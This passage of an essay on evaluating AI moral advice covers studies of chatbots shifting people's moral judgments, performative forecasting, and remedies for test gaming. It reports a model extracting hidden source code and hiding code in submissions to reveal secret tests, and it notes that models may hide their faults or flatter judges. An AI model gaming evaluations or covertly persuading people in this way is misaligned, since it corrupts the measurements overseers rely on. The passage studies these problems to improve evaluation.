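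There is some evidence that chatbots can influence moral judgments in this way. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people discuss 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that reasoned either from rules or from outcomes. Each chatbot strengthened people's tendency to judge as it did and left the other tendency unchanged. Both effects remained two weeks later, when participants judged the dilemmas without the chatbot, although the effect on rule-based judgment had weakened. Participants judged the same dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their earlier answers.

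Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a stricter view if a rating was below 5 and a more lenient one if it was above 5. The low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and were 4.7 two weeks later. The high ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.1 and then to 7.0. Extreme ratings tend to drift toward the middle anyway, which is also where the chatbot was pushing them. Teng and colleagues report that extra analyses ruled this out as the explanation, but the sample is small.

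Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that discussed nothing moral. Teng and colleagues take this as a sign that participants hadn't noticed its influence, which is plausible, though nobody seems to have asked them directly. If they hadn't noticed, a tester can't find out whether a machine has swayed a panel by asking its members.

Economists have long known that a forecast can change what it forecasts. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that Oskar Morgenstern thought this made accurate economic forecasting impossible. In 1954 Herbert Simon and others replied that a forecast can, in principle, equal the outcome it causes. In ethics, that possibility is part of the problem, because a machine could make its own forecast accurate by persuading people. If a panel would settle at 30 percent approval after hearing a machine argue for 30, and at 70 percent after hearing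 one argue for 70, both forecasts would be accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) similarly concludes that well-calibrated forecasts of this kind are always achievable but not always desirable.

Better scoring only partly helps. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that when a forecaster has limited influence on the outcome of a yes-or-no question, a tester can design scores that reward forecasts very close to what the forecaster expects to happen once it has made them. No such scores exist for questions with more than two possible outcomes, and even the yes-or-no scores would reward both machines in the example.

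*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) suggests forecasting what will happen under each possible response to the forecast. For instance, a machine could forecast what a panel will conclude if its members read a particular briefing. This removes the influence of the forecast itself, but not the influence of earlier conversations the members had with the machine.

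### Checkable fields get gamed too

A defender of the substitutes could say that machines also cheat on tests with correct answers. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on these tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated this way (METR, 2026). On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

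| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon (hours) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| As success | over 270 | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement, so the objection has some force. Cheating can ruin a measurement even when the tasks have correct answers.

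But METR could identify the cheating because each task had rules and required a working program, so a model that copied the expected answer had not done the work. METR could therefore mark those attempts as failures, and other testers can write new tasks that are harder to exploit. METR could do this only for the cheating it detected, and it warns that a future model with fewer visible faults might only have learned to hide them. If a machine persuades a philosopher with a subtle but bad argument about what people owe to future generations, she records that she agrees, and there is no rule or working program that could be used to show that the machine cheated.

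### Partial remedies

Hidden test questions stop a machine from memorising answers. If it scores 90 on published dilemmas and 70 on new ones, about 20 points probably come from familiarity with the published set. But test questions are hard to keep secret. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's secret tests. A high score on new dilemmas doesn't rule out gaming either, because a machine that has learned which answers philosophers approve of will do just as well on questions it has never seen.

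Judges who never interact with the machine are harder for it to flatter. In a second study, Naveed and Fain had 198 people write emails and revise them after feedback from one of the four versions of the assistant. A grader that didn't know which version had helped then scored the final emails, and their quality did not differ significantly between versions. The grader was itself a language model from the same company as the assistant, though. A similar method could work for moral advice, with judges reading what a person decided and what happened to everyone involved, but nothing the machine wrote. This would remove flattery and much of the persuasion, but the judges would still apply their own moral views, which the machine might also have shaped if they use it themselves.

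If the judges have to see arguments, the tester can limit the arguments' length. When Hackenburg and colleagues' AI was held to human length and speed, it was as persuasive as the coached debaters but no longer more so. The tester can also ask the judges again some months later, when most of the effect of a conversation has faded.

*Using several judges* helps if different things persuade them. In the model, if persuasiveness has a spread of 3 for each judge and their weaknesses are unrelated, averaging nine judges' scores cuts the spread to 1 and raises the winning answer's quality from 1.0 back to 2.3. If all nine share the same weaknesses, the average is no better than a single judge's score.

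A developer can also keep one panel's ratings out of training. Suppose training raises a machine's approval by 15 points with the panel that supplied the training ratings and by 3 points with the panel that was kept out. About 12 points of the gain then come from the first panel's particular tastes. The other 3 could come from better judgment, or from appealing to weaknesses that both panels share.
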